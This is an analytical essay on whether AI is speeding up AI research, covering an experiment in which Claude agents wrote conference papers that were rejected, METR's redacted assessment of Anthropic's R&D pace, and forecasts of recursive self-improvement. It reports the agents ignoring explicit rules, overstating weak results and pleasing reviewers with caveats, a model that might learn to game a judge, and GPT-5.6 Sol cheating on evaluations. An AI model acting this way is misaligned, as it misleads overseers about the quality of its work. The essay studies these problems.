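Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know what agents do when nobody has reduced the question to a number. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent could not look up the findings, and the papers' authors knew the questions well enough to judge an answer. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model credits, further credits for experiments on graphics chips, and full access to a computer and the web. The authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission:

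| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN, a model for tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both verdicts were clear rejections, although the agents had done all the engineering without human help. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had written by hand or generated, got weak negative results, and presented them as real findings.

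Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They finished early with more than half of their model credits unused, although their instructions encouraged them to use the rest. They also ignored explicit rules, such as the limit on the paper's length.

A missing verifier does not fully explain these failures. The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments. In the precision formula, $p$ was close to zero, so even a perfect judge would have had nothing good to select. A judge of this quality might still be useful as a training reward, but nobody has shown that a model would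 learn to do better research from it, and the model could learn to write papers that merely please the judge.

The evidence comes from only two papers. The authors knew an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness, and nearly all the same failures appeared, so the choice of model or harness is unlikely to be the main cause. Both models are older than those companies now use internally.

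Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, one of three submissions from the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above a workshop's acceptance threshold, and the developers of another system, Zochi, reported an acceptance at a major conference. But conference review is a noisy verifier. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each of 20 weak papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets in is 88%.

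Kirgis and colleagues' result bears mainly on direction. Their agents began with reasonable ideas but lacked the judgement to see that an experiment was too small to answer the question, and that starting again was worth the remaining budget. This is a practical example of the earlier problem of goals that are hard to measure, because an agent cannot work toward "a convincing answer" by measuring its progress at each step.

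### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data to assess how fast a whole company is progressing, which experiments on single tasks can't establish. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

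*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's account of the information it could see. This included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and compute, headcount, staff surveys, amounts of code, and spending on agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

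Anthropic's other condition was a right to redact anything that was not public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it.

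METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic, which makes its conclusions more credible but can't replace the missing evidence. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

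### A doubled pace and what it depends on

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The best public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

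The interval does not cover every source of doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's explanation for the lower figure is that either Anthropic's earlier results were understated or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The ratio depends on the old rate as much as the new one. If a hypothetical company gains 30 points a year now and gained 16 before, it has sped up 1.9 times, but if it really gained 21 before, the ratio is only 1.4. METR acknowledges that earlier growth may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

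Infobae explains that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic published earlier because it includes newer models the company has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Outside researchers can't test these models.

The index covers tasks with clear answers because software can score them, and METR warns that this may exaggerate the real improvement. Training with verifiable rewards improves the abilities that a program can check, so scores on an index of checkable tasks could start rising twice as fast while judgement about research improves much more slowly. Restricting the claim to "well-specified tasks," as METR does, therefore narrows it considerably.

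### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, but says this is substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, doubling the pace adds one year of old-pace progress per year, and AI supplies 0.8 of that year. Anthropic would then move at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI would make it about 1.7 times as fast.

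On that reading, METR's estimate is closer to Anthropic's own view in August than the headline suggests. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. METR nevertheless thinks the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

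Other causes probably contributed a lot to the speedup in late 2025, as METR says. Progress has sped up before without much help from automated researchers. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These models first appeared in late 2024, inside METR's baseline period, so their arrival does not by itself explain a change after October 2025, but it does show that a new training method can speed up progress.

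Staff reports point to a much larger effect, but METR treats them as very weak evidence. In informal polls on the company's Slack, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Respondents put little effort into these answers, and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company, since a researcher who writes code ten times faster may still have to wait for the same training run.

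Counts of code are also a weak measure of productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

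### Why a tenfold gain in labour may only double progress

Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how a large gain for each researcher and a modest gain for the company can both be real. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

Her argument starts from two sources of progress, more training compute and better algorithms. Let $g_c$ and $g_a$ be their old contributions to the rate of progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and total progress doubles, algorithms must improve $x$ times as fast as before, where

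$$g_c + x\,g_a = 2(g_c + g_a), \qquad x = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_a}$$

$x$ is 3 if compute and algorithms contributed equally, and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as algorithms. Cotra estimates that $x$ is about 2.5 to 3, but widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need compute. Cotra uses a standard economic model in which the two matter equally:

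$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must grow by the square of the desired speedup, a factor of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so the factor must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a factor of roughly 10, with wide uncertainty. This is close to what the staff reported, but both figures are uncertain and could easily agree by chance.

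Her model does not treat human judgement as a separate input. If choosing directions and checking results were a third input, as important as the other two and no faster than before, the rest of the labour would need to grow by the cube of the speedup, or 8 to 27 times. The same doubling of progress could then occur despite a tight human limit on speed, if AI had multiplied the rest of the labour enough. Nobody has measured which version is closer to the truth, and the public figures fit both.

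### The search for a bottleneck

METR saw no evidence that shortages of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It said it was not confident in this assessment and that its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis.

The public version of this finding does not list verifiers or research judgement as a separate bottleneck. A shortage of good training tasks would presumably count as a shortage of data, so the finding gives some reason to doubt that tasks and answer keys will run out within a year. It is weaker evidence on whether people will ask the right questions. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

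Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the day of publication, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said the exact size of the speedup was hard to determine. He read METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

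Two weeks later, METR examined publicly available models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. METR had already had this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating made its time horizon impossible to pin down. If models improve faster than people can write harder tests, the first effect is that outsiders lose track of the improvement. A self-improvement loop that relies on the same tests would also lose its training signal, but a company can keep going for some time with private tasks and the judgement of its staff.

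Some of the best evidence that AI does worse on ordinary work than on tests comes from other companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can complete. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because software has to mark each attempt as a success or a failure. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures, so his result and METR's may each be right, but about different companies.

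### Faster work and better choices

Eryk Salvaggio, a writer on technology, argues that gains on checkable tasks do not imply gains in choosing research directions. The two rejected papers and the unoriginal ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun fit this view. METR's findings do not contradict it, since people at Anthropic still direct the research. However, the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues began with directions close to those of the human authors. This counts against a strong version of Salvaggio's view, since it shows that agents can already exercise at least some of what people call research taste.

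His argument also leaves open how much harm the limit would do. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's view that most progress between rare breakthroughs is incremental work, which Claude already handles well. Even if the model never develops good research taste, Anthropic expects faster progress to compound, because people would need to do only a small part of the work. This claim is about speed, and people would still have to choose the direction. A wrong choice would waste compute faster than it used to.

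The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI self-improvement to be real but lossy, with only part of each gain carrying through to the next round. His view explains why a reported twelvefold gain for individuals might come with only a doubling for the company. It also fits the result in which an agent closed half of the post-training gap alone and three quarters with help. But such losses need not stop the process. In Cotra's square-root model, increasing labour from 10 to 100 times its original level raises the rate of discovery from about 3 to 10 times its original level, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. METR did not see strong diminishing returns, which counts against losses already growing quickly, but the basis for that finding is mostly secret, which limits how far it can be trusted.

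Those who expect faster progress can point to a rise in its pace without a matching rise in the growth of compute, which the other two views do not predict. METR concludes cautiously that there is a significant risk of further acceleration, but that it may have missed a bottleneck. Cotra and Mowshowitz go further. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within about a year if the acceleration compounds, and Mowshowitz notes that one would bring full recursive self-improvement in about the same time. The figure of 1.4 for all developers, Naam's data on real tasks and the two rejected papers are all evidence against such a simple extrapolation.

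The evidence is weakest on how capable these systems could eventually become. A 12-month forecast can't show whether progress will hit a ceiling in two years, and two failures by mid-2026 models can't show that a ceiling exists. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether present training methods and architectures could give a model good research judgement. Earlier experiments on RLVR give some reason for doubt, since many models became more reliable but solved few problems they couldn't solve before. However, a company can add new data, tasks and training methods whenever a self-improvement loop stalls.

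Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more unpublished questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. The results would help decide between these views. If the authors' ratings rise about as fast as benchmark scores, the limit on direction is weakening along with the limit on speed. If the ratings barely move while benchmark scores keep climbing, Salvaggio's distinction holds in the kind of research where it matters most.
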